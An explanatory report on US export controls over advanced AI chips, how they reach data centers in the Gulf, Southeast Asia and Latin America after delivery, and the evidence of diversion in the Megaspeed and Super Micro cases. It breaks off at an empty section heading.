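# Export-control exposure of AI data centers in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Latin America

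## How can US law reach a chip that is already in a foreign data center?

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before exporting certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States applies them to the processors that train and run large AI models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these processors, and factories in Taiwan make them. Data center operators around the world buy them, including operators in the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and Latin America. The US rules have changed repeatedly since October 2022, most recently on 19 November 2026, so an operator may have bought chips under one set of rules and now have to repair them, rent them out or add to them under another.

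The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centers in third countries.

The EAR distinguish between whether BIS has jurisdiction over an item, such as a server rack in Malaysia, and whether anyone needs a license to do something with it. Items under BIS jurisdiction are "subject to the EAR", but many of them need no license for most destinations. BIS warns readers of *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, not to confuse the two questions.

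### Why a chip made in Taiwan counts

BIS has jurisdiction over everything inside the United States and over US-origin items wherever they are, however long ago they were exported. According to BIS's guidance for foreign companies on reexports (2015), the EAR continue to apply to a US-origin item no matter how many times its owners resell or reship it.

A chip made in a Taiwanese factory is a foreign-produced item, which BIS reaches through a separate rule, the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad with certain US technology remains subject to US rules. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) can apply to a chip in two cases. Either the chip is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or the factory that made it, or any "major component" of that factory, is the product of listed US technology. A major component is any equipment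 essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built on US technology can therefore bring a factory's chips under the rule, and a leading-edge chip factory has many such machines.

Both routes apply only to products that BIS has listed by export classification. For AI the main ones are 3A090, which covers processors above certain performance limits, and 4A090, which covers computers and servers that contain them. "Advanced chips" here means items in those two classes. (The November 2026 rule has "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.)

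The rule also has a geographical condition, which BIS has steadily broadened. An earlier version covered advanced chips only if they were going to China or Macau. Later versions added other countries of concern, and then chips going anywhere in the world to a company with a Chinese headquarters. Under the 2024 text, this rule still did not make a chip subject to the EAR if it was shipped straight from Taiwan to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced, extended the geographical condition to every country. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of that scheme but kept the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

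A foreign-made server is also subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin parts exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a short list of countries under the strictest controls. Only parts that would need a license for the destination count. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removes the exemption below these thresholds for anyone who knows that the server is going to a use the rule restricts.

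### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Even when a chip is under US jurisdiction, a license is needed only if BIS has attached a license requirement to a particular act. The EAR recognize three such acts, including exports and reexports. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, as when an operator moves servers from Singapore to Indonesia.

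The third act is the in-country transfer, which is how US law reaches a chip that never moves. In the 2015 guidance, BIS still describes it as a shipment or release from one person to another within one foreign country. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines it more broadly as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. An operator that hands its machines to a different company, or uses them for a different purpose, may be making a transfer, which can require a license.

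Renting out computing power fits awkwardly into this scheme because a tenant who uses chips over a network (remote access) never takes possession of them. For years, BIS treated such rentals as outside its controls. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country. The November 2026 rule narrows that freedom by applying the license requirement when someone ships or transfers the hardware for that use. It does not declare the rental itself to be an export.

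### Destination, user and use

A license requirement can arise from where the chip is going, from who will have it, or from what they will do with it.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, three of which matter for chips. Country Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 lists countries that raise missile technology concerns, including the Gulf states, and D:5 lists countries under an arms embargo, including China. In October 2023, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement for advanced chips to all three groups, except for countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. That requirement did not cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The November 2026 rule adds these five countries by name, on the ground that they carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with an unauthorized user,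 use or place.

BIS restricts chips by user in two ways. It keeps lists of named companies and people, discussed below, and it applies a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on where the chips are. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group that buys advanced chips for a building in Malaysia needs a license just as its parent would in China. Using a local company as the final recipient does not avoid the requirement, because the 2024 text of the foreign direct product rule applied the test to any party to the transaction, whether purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about which older provisions still applied. BIS issued guidance in June 2026 to settle this, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that the license requirement stands for companies with a headquarters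 or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

Controls on use are the oldest of the three. BIS has long required licenses for any goods bound for weapons programs. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, applies the same method to data centers. It requires a license for advanced chips in any country if they will supply large amounts of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test.

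A transaction has to pass all three tests separately. For example, the new requirement for Thailand does not apply to chips for US-headquartered companies if the seller files certain reports. But an American cloud company with a data center in Thailand still needs a license if it plans to rent a large share of those chips to a Chinese customer, because of how the chips will be used. This layering has drawn complaints from the start. One commenter on the 2022 rules told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them and that cautious firms would "over-comply" by refusing lawful trade. BIS disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

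### How the rules measure computing power

Whether a chip is advanced, and whether a tenant's share of a data center is large, are questions of quantity. The unit is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center processor, performs up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Sales material also lists a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS counts the lower one. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision. With 8-bit numbers, for example, an H100 runs about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost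 the same TPP.

The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for a large amount of computing power at 12 million TPP combined across chips, which is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or about 95 typical eight-chip servers.

### Knowledge, licenses and penalties

Many of these requirements apply only to someone who has "knowledge" of the relevant fact, for example that a buyer's parent is in China. The legal meaning of knowledge is wider than the ordinary one. According to the BIS definition, quoted in a 2004 notice, it includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A seller who suspects the answer and deliberately avoids asking therefore has knowledge. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, dates the standard in the EAR to 1996 and says US anti-bribery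 law has used the same concept since 1988 for companies that pay bribes through agents. In the 2004 notice, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test and replacing the phrase "high probability", but the older wording survived.

The data-center control applies based on what the exporter, reexporter or transferor knew at the time of the transaction. A supplier who made honest and sensible inquiries in 2024 is not treated as having known about a Chinese tenant who appears in 2026. The operator who signs up that tenant does have knowledge, and its transfer then needs a license. If there are warning signs ("red flags" in the EAR), a company must inquire further before it goes ahead.

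A chip can arrive lawfully in three ways. If the seller needed no license, the export filing carries the code NLR. The seller may instead have used a license exception, which BIS defines as a standing authorization to ship, on stated conditions, goods that would otherwise need a license. Or BIS may have licensed the particular transaction. BIS can still approve exports that need a license. In 2023 it adopted a presumption of approval for most applications outside the arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of denial for China and for companies that meet the headquarters test.

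Whether a chip was exported under a license matters after delivery, because a license can carry conditions that continue to bind the buyer. For example, a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers rigorously and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. A chip exported without a license has no such conditions attached, but its owner also has no document showing that BIS approved what the owner was doing.

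BIS cannot send officers into a foreign data center, so its leverage comes from controlling what the operator can buy next. After a violation, it can impose civil penalties and deny a company the right to receive US exports, in which case nobody may reexport an item subject to the EAR to that company. Willful violations can also bring criminal prosecution in the United States. For a data center, the most serious threat may be the Entity List, a register of companies and people whom BIS regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy. In most cases, any supplier needs a license to send a listed company any item subject to the EAR, including everyday industrial goods. BIS can add a name without a court judgment. In the November 2026 rule, it threatens foreign companies that take part in evasion with listing and temporary export bans. Host-country law still applies, and BIS states in *Part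 734* that complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from obeying it.

### What can happen after delivery

A data center's exposure is the risk that it can no longer lawfully use, add to, repair or resell its chips, or that the chips will lose value, because export rules change or someone questions a past transaction. Ordinarily, running the chips as before for the same customers is not one of the three regulated acts and needs no license.

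If a data center was supplying large amounts of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test before the November 2026 rule came out, BIS requires it to get a license within 90 days of 19 November 2026 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The rule makes a large exception for some of these existing tenants by exempting computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

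A past violation can also make it unlawful to operate a chip. General Prohibition Ten, in part 736 of the EAR, forbids anyone to sell, finance, use, store or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Lenders and repair firms can therefore violate it, just as owners can. This explains why BIS reassured data-center operators in its June 2026 guidance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS told bona fide operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips.

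Otherwise, exposure becomes real when something changes:

- Expansion means new chips, and each shipment falls under the rules in force when it ships. A second hall identical to the first may need a license that the first did not.
- A repair can involve two or three regulated acts. A replacement processor from abroad is a new export or reexport, and a failed server that goes to a workshop in another country and comes back is a reexport each way.
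- If the owner resells the chips abroad, that is a reexport; if it resells them at home, that is an in-country transfer. A rule that shrinks the pool of lawful buyers also lowers the price, which is why a lender with chips as collateral shares the exposure.
- A new owner can change the result of the headquarters test. Should a Chinese group buy the operator, later deliveries need a license even though the building, the staff and the local company are the same. Where the chips themselves pass to another company, the sale is also a transfer.
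- A new tenant can change the end use without anyone touching the hardware. If the tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country and its share of the computing power passes the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license first. Morrison Foerster add that this holds even for a company that had no part in the original sale.

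## Which rules applied when each country bought its chips?

An ordinary company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia has needed a US license for advanced chips since late 2023. In Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, a similar company could in practice buy the same chips without one for another three years. The rules that apply are those in force on the day a chip ships, even if the buyer signed the contract earlier, so an operator that took several deliveries may own chips that arrived under different rules.

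The table shows whether a local company needed a license in each period to buy data-center processors at least as powerful as Nvidia's H100 for commercial use. This applies to companies that had no parent in an arms-embargoed country and were not on any BIS list.

| Country | Oct 2022 to 16 Nov 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 to 14 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 to 18 Nov 2026 | Since 19 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
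| UAE (D:4) | No, unless a BIS letter to the chipmaker covered the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia (D:4) | No, unless a BIS letter to the chipmaker covered the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam (D:1) | No | Yes | Yes, while in D:1 | Yes, while in D:1 |
| Malaysia | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | Yes |
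| Indonesia | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | Yes |
| Chile | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | No |
| Mexico | No | No | On paper, but not enforced | No |

By contrast, a local subsidiary of a Chinese group has needed a license in all ten countries since 17 November 2023, according to BIS.

### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2023

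In October 2022, BIS created the export classifications for advanced chips and began to require a license to send them to China, citing China's military modernization and surveillance. It later extended the requirement to Macau. This changed nothing for buyers in the ten countries. Even a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, if it was not on a BIS list, could buy an advanced chip for use there, because the license requirement depended on where the chip was going, not who owned the buyer.

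BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing that US officials had told it to get licenses for some H100 and older A100 chips going to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. Nvidia did not name the customers or countries in the filing. A Gulf operator that bought Nvidia chips that summer therefore cannot tell from the published rules whether its seller needed a license, and would have to ask for the seller's export records.

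The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, made the license requirement public and general. BIS applied it to countries in its existing Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, and Vietnam was in D:1. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Mexico were in none of the three. Importing a rack of H100s therefore required a license for a hospital in Riyadh but not for a reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

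Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam among the affected countries in an October 2023 filing. A week later it told investors that the US government had made the requirement effective immediately for its data-center processors. For those chips, the requirement took effect in the three countries on 23 October 2023, about three weeks earlier than the table shows.

Buyers in the Gulf and Vietnam could still expect to get licenses, since BIS presumed approval for most applications from outside the arms-embargoed countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, counted 22 embargoed countries, plus Macau. The firm also cited press reports that BIS would update its rules at least once a year, so an operator planning a data center in 2024 had reason to expect further changes.

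Two other parts of the October 2023 rule became important later. BIS split advanced chips into a more powerful class, 3A090.a, which includes the H100, and a weaker class, 3A090.b. It also introduced the headquarters test, which applied to both.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last full week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the more powerful class of chips to any country. BIS reasoned in part that limits on some destinations had pushed buyers toward others. It cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

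Although the requirement was worldwide, the rule treated countries very differently. The United States and eighteen close partners formed a favored group, listed in full in CustomsMobile's copy of the official list, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Companies based in those countries could buy under a license exception if they made certain promises about resale and rental. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including the ten in the table, fell in between, so Singapore and Mexico were in the same category as Saudi Arabia.

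For countries in the middle category, BIS set a cap on total computing power. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the figures in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Each country could have 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027. An H100 counts for about 15,800 TPP, so the cap works out like this:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s per country

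BIS would presume approval for applications up to the cap and denial for those above it. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get its cap doubled, but in July 2025 the list of such governments was still empty. Data-center operators that BIS had vetted in advance faced separate limits. For example, one based in a favored country could place no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any single country outside the favored group.

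The caps would hardly have affected smaller buyers. A license exception let a company outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it signed a certificate. This included companies in the Gulf and Vietnam, which had needed licenses since 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule would therefore have loosened requirements for a small buyer in Riyadh, while a large buyer in Kuala Lumpur would have needed a license for the first time.

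The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS did not require anyone to comply until 15 May. A clause for shipments in progress protected only goods that were already on board a carrier that day and arrived by 16 June. It would not have protected an operator in Johor that signed a contract in February for delivery in August.

The four-month delay gave buyers in Southeast Asia and Latin America an obvious reason to bring orders forward. BIS had recognized this general problem in 2023, when it answered a request for longer notice periods by writing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. But there is no firm evidence that buyers in these ten countries rushed orders in early 2025. A rise in shipments would not prove it, because operators were building new data centers anyway. A slump after the deadline, the other usual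 sign of a rush, would be hard to interpret because BIS dropped the requirement two days before it was due to start.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and several US partners had protested against. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), updated after the announcement, BIS said that it would formally rescind the rule later, that a replacement would follow, and that its officials were not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The formal rescission came 18 months later, in the November 2026 rule.

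During that time the AI Diffusion Rule remained part of the published regulations. A seller who sent H100s to an ordinary company in Malaysia or Chile in early 2026 was following the announced policy but, unless an exception applied, breaking the written rule. It was also unclear whether US law covered some Taiwanese-made chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule its worldwide scope.

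Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the press release. The GAO concluded in its 12 May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to Congress and the GAO before it can take effect, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies should keep checking their transactions against it.

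BIS seems unlikely to punish a seller for relying on its own announcement. Pillsbury acknowledges that companies could argue they had relied on it, and in the November 2026 rule BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The remaining risk comes from General Prohibition Ten, which can make it unlawful to deal in a chip after a violation, and from the five-year time limit for penalties. A June 2025 shipment could therefore come into question until June 2030.

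The pause probably gave no relief to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, although BIS's wording leaves some doubt. BIS's headquarters guidance of 31 May, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), describes the non-enforcement policy as applying to "the destination-based license requirements" for the more powerful chips. Read alone, those words would cover a sale to the UAE. But the guidance also distinguishes destinations that needed a license before the AI Diffusion Rule from those that did not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in an article on Mondaq (2026), reads the pause as covering only the newer requirements and says the policy changed none of those from before 2025. BIS also kept granting licenses for individual Gulf sales in this period, which would have been pointless if sellers did not need them.

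### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a license during the pause?

The headquarters test caused a sharper dispute. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the test for the more powerful chips from the section on end users to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph that contained the new worldwide requirement. A few months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sellers could then ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still needed a license for H100s, since the only text requiring one was in a paragraph that BIS had apparently set aside.

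An anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author alleged that the pause had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. On Sunday, 31 May, BIS published its guidance, which said that the requirement dated from November 2023, so the pause had never covered it and sellers still needed licenses.

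Tech Times also relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. In the guidance, BIS made no finding on these alleged shipments. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, treated the episode as proof of an enforcement gap. It objected that BIS had announced no new enforcement measures and was letting firms keep using chips they had bought without a license. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing criticized the guidance but that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction.

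BIS has the stronger historical argument, because the headquarters test is older than the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS had moved the test, and for a year it did not publicly explain how the move fit with the pause. A seller who shipped to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore without a license in late 2025 could cite that lack of explanation to BIS, but it would not substitute for a license.

The move also changed what BIS has to prove. Under the 2023 wording, it had to show that the seller had knowledge of the buyer's Chinese headquarters or parent. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, Hogan Lovells points out that § 742.6 imposes strict liability, so a seller can violate it unknowingly. A distributor that made reasonable inquiries during this period but missed a Chinese parent behind a Malaysian customer could still be liable, and its inquiries would only help reduce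 any penalty.

### What the November 2026 rule "restores"

Buyers in the Gulf already needed licenses before the November 2026 rule, which brought back an older wording of the requirements. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS "restores prior license requirements" for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, which could give the impression that these buyers had not needed licenses until then.

From November 2023, the regulations listed the three country groups as the destinations that needed a license. In January 2025, BIS replaced that list with a worldwide requirement for the more powerful chips and kept the list only for the weaker ones. Saudi Arabia still needed a license for H100s, but now under the same rule as every other country. When BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November 2026, it had to put the three groups back, because otherwise an ordinary Saudi company could have bought H100s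 without a license while still needing one for weaker chips. BIS describes the five named countries as an addition to "the current license requirements" and does not present the restored list as a new burden on the Gulf.

An operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh should be able to show a license or license exception for every H100-class chip that has arrived since late 2023, including during the 18-month pause. The same applies to operators in Vietnam while the country is in Country Group D:1. BIS can move countries between groups, so a Vietnamese operator needs to check the list that applied on each shipping date.

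Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil had no earlier requirement of this kind to restore. The new destination requirement changed their position on 19 November 2026, but it does not make a 2024 shipment a violation. Chile and Mexico have returned to their position before the AI Diffusion Rule. Ordinary buyers there need no license unless the Commerce Secretary adds their country to those five countries.

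## What is the evidence that chips were diverted through third countries?

There is good evidence that smugglers have taken restricted Nvidia chips into China. One businessman pleaded guilty in a Texas case in 2025, a defendant in New York signed a plea agreement in 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive has told the Senate that he believes smuggling is happening. It is much less clear how many chips have reached China, or whether working data centers in other countries supplied them. US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating the best-known case, that of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and their findings may answer part of that question.

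### Diversion and rental

In the simplest form of diversion, a buyer tells its supplier that servers are for a data center in Malaysia and then smuggles them to Shenzhen. A Chinese company can also use the chips without smuggling them, by renting servers that stay in Malaysia and having its engineers log in from Shenzhen. BIS left these remote rentals uncontrolled until November 2026.

Chips can be diverted without being shipped onward. For example, a Malaysian company that hides its Chinese parent to buy H100s without a license has diverted them, even if they never leave the delivery address.

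Much of the published evidence fits more than one of these explanations. Customs records can show that servers arrived in Malaysia, but not whether they are still there. A list of Chinese customers suggests that a company rents out its chips, but it might also smuggle them. Even an Nvidia chip found in China may be there legally. The Commerce Department has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced American chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to Newsday's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The best proof of physical diversion would be a shipping record, or a serial number that turns up in the wrong country.

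### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed International's total assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to Singapore company records first reported by the South China Morning Post and cited in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026). Its revenue rose from almost nothing to $294 million over the same period.

Most of the money seems to have gone into Nvidia hardware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a believable price for an advanced chip and its share of a server. If all of them were H100s, Megaspeed would have bought more than two and a half times the 50,000 that the AI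 Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Singapore.

Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) gives a larger figure, $13.3 billion, for the total value of contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware in Megaspeed's records. It adds that the records did not show the hardware reaching China. The total is a poor measure of what Megaspeed received, because a buyer can cancel a contract or take delivery years later.

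Buying on this scale was not in itself a violation, because ordinary Singapore companies did not in practice need a license at the time. The purchases would be unlawful if, for example, Megaspeed had an undisclosed Chinese parent or bought the servers to send them to China.

### The US investigation

The Commerce Department began its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after officials noticed suspicious activity, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in Techkoll's *USA:s justitiedepartement leder brottsutredning mot Nvidiakunden Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments first publicly confirmed a criminal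 investigation, led by the Justice Department, in November 2026.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it banned the company, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Some of these chips may have been ordered before the ban, and a buyer does not break US law merely by getting around a supplier's private ban. But the imports show that a chipmaker's own ban can do little once its chips are in other companies' servers.

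On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York made the first official allegation that Megaspeed's chips went to China. It came in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, in a case they had opened in March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says they charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". His alleged partners were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked there. According to the department, as quoted in Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged "their onward shipment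 to China".

The most specific allegation involves a server maker that prosecutors do not name. It put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw then told a broker to have a Japanese front company buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that some of the servers contained Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. If the allegation is true, Megaspeed got around the hold by having someone else place the order. A supplier that checks only the name on the order would miss this.

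### Singapore's inquiry and the Malaysian servers

Police in Singapore have been investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, lied about servers they bought. This is a question of local law, as Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the inquiry began in February 2025 without a request from any foreign government. The companies had sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore.

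Singaporean authorities could not settle this from the country's own records, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for help. The ministry says that Super Micro provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little about the company. This is only Singapore's account, but it describes a foreign government struggling to get information from American investigators, when the reverse is usually assumed.

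BIS visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 for a post-shipment verification, which checks whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Megaspeed cooperated voluntarily. The ministry does not give the result. A police interview in Singapore on the same day suggests that the visit took place there. If it did, inspectors could have read documents and questioned managers but could hardly have counted servers in Malaysia.

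The police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and impounded her passport. In February 2026, they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense over the declarations. They also found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation continues into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began.

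Her role matters to anyone checking who controls a buyer. According to Farrell, she stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but US prosecutors allege that an executive whose history matches hers "maintained a leadership role". Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was less important at Megaspeed than she claimed. She has not been charged in the US case.

In Malaysia, Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centers and brings in its own servers. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports the trade ministry's statement of 13 November 2026 that it had never cleared either company and was reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported the chips. Officials had visited the data centers, but the ministry called those visits routine. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and has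 required one to export, transship or re-export high-performance US chips only since July 2025, so permit records would not cover chips that left before then.

### What Megaspeed says, and what remains unproven

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of its directors said in November 2026 that the company took its US export-control obligations "extremely seriously" and was ready to cooperate fully with investigators. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs.

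The best evidence of how many chips were diverted would be an independent count of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs, but none is public. If nearly all of them are running in Malaysian data centers, Megaspeed was mostly a rental business and any diversion was a small part of it. It would be very hard to explain tens of thousands of missing GPUs innocently. The US charges cover particular orders and do not specify what share of Megaspeed's total purchases went to China. The defendants are three individuals, and prosecutors still have to prove their case.

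### What the December hearings established

House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private on 1 December 2026, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

Huang admitted to the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He presented the smuggling to the Senate as his belief and provided no documents or estimate of the number of chips.

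Huang blamed leakage from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer." Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That may well be true, but Megaspeed does not fully fit his account, because Newsday describes it as a customer and cloud partner of Nvidia itself. Huang also said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports, so Nvidia apparently lacked a full list of Megaspeed's affiliates more than a year after it stopped selling to the company.

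On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. After the indictment five days later, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement. It has also announced that it will require some data centers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

### The server maker case

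Prosecutors added Shao to a case that began in March 2026 with charges against Liaw, Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The three allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which repackaged some of them and sent $510 million worth to China, according to *Three men charged with illegally smuggling advanced AI chips into China*, an NBC News report from that month.

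Later coverage often values the diverted servers at $2.5 billion, as the Justice Department's December statement reportedly does. $510 million is the safer figure for hardware that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Neither figure measures what went through Megaspeed, because both come from the March charges.

If the allegations are accurate, official inspections can fail. The defendants allegedly set up "dummy" servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China, so that US inspectors would find the expected number. According to the FBI's account in Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026), they also fabricated documents and staged equipment for inventory audits. An inspector who counts machines without switching them on could miss the substitution.

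Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is awaiting trial. Sun pleaded not guilty, then signed a plea agreement in September. Chang and Shao are still at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faces charges (Ehsan, *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, 2026).

### The Texas relabelling case

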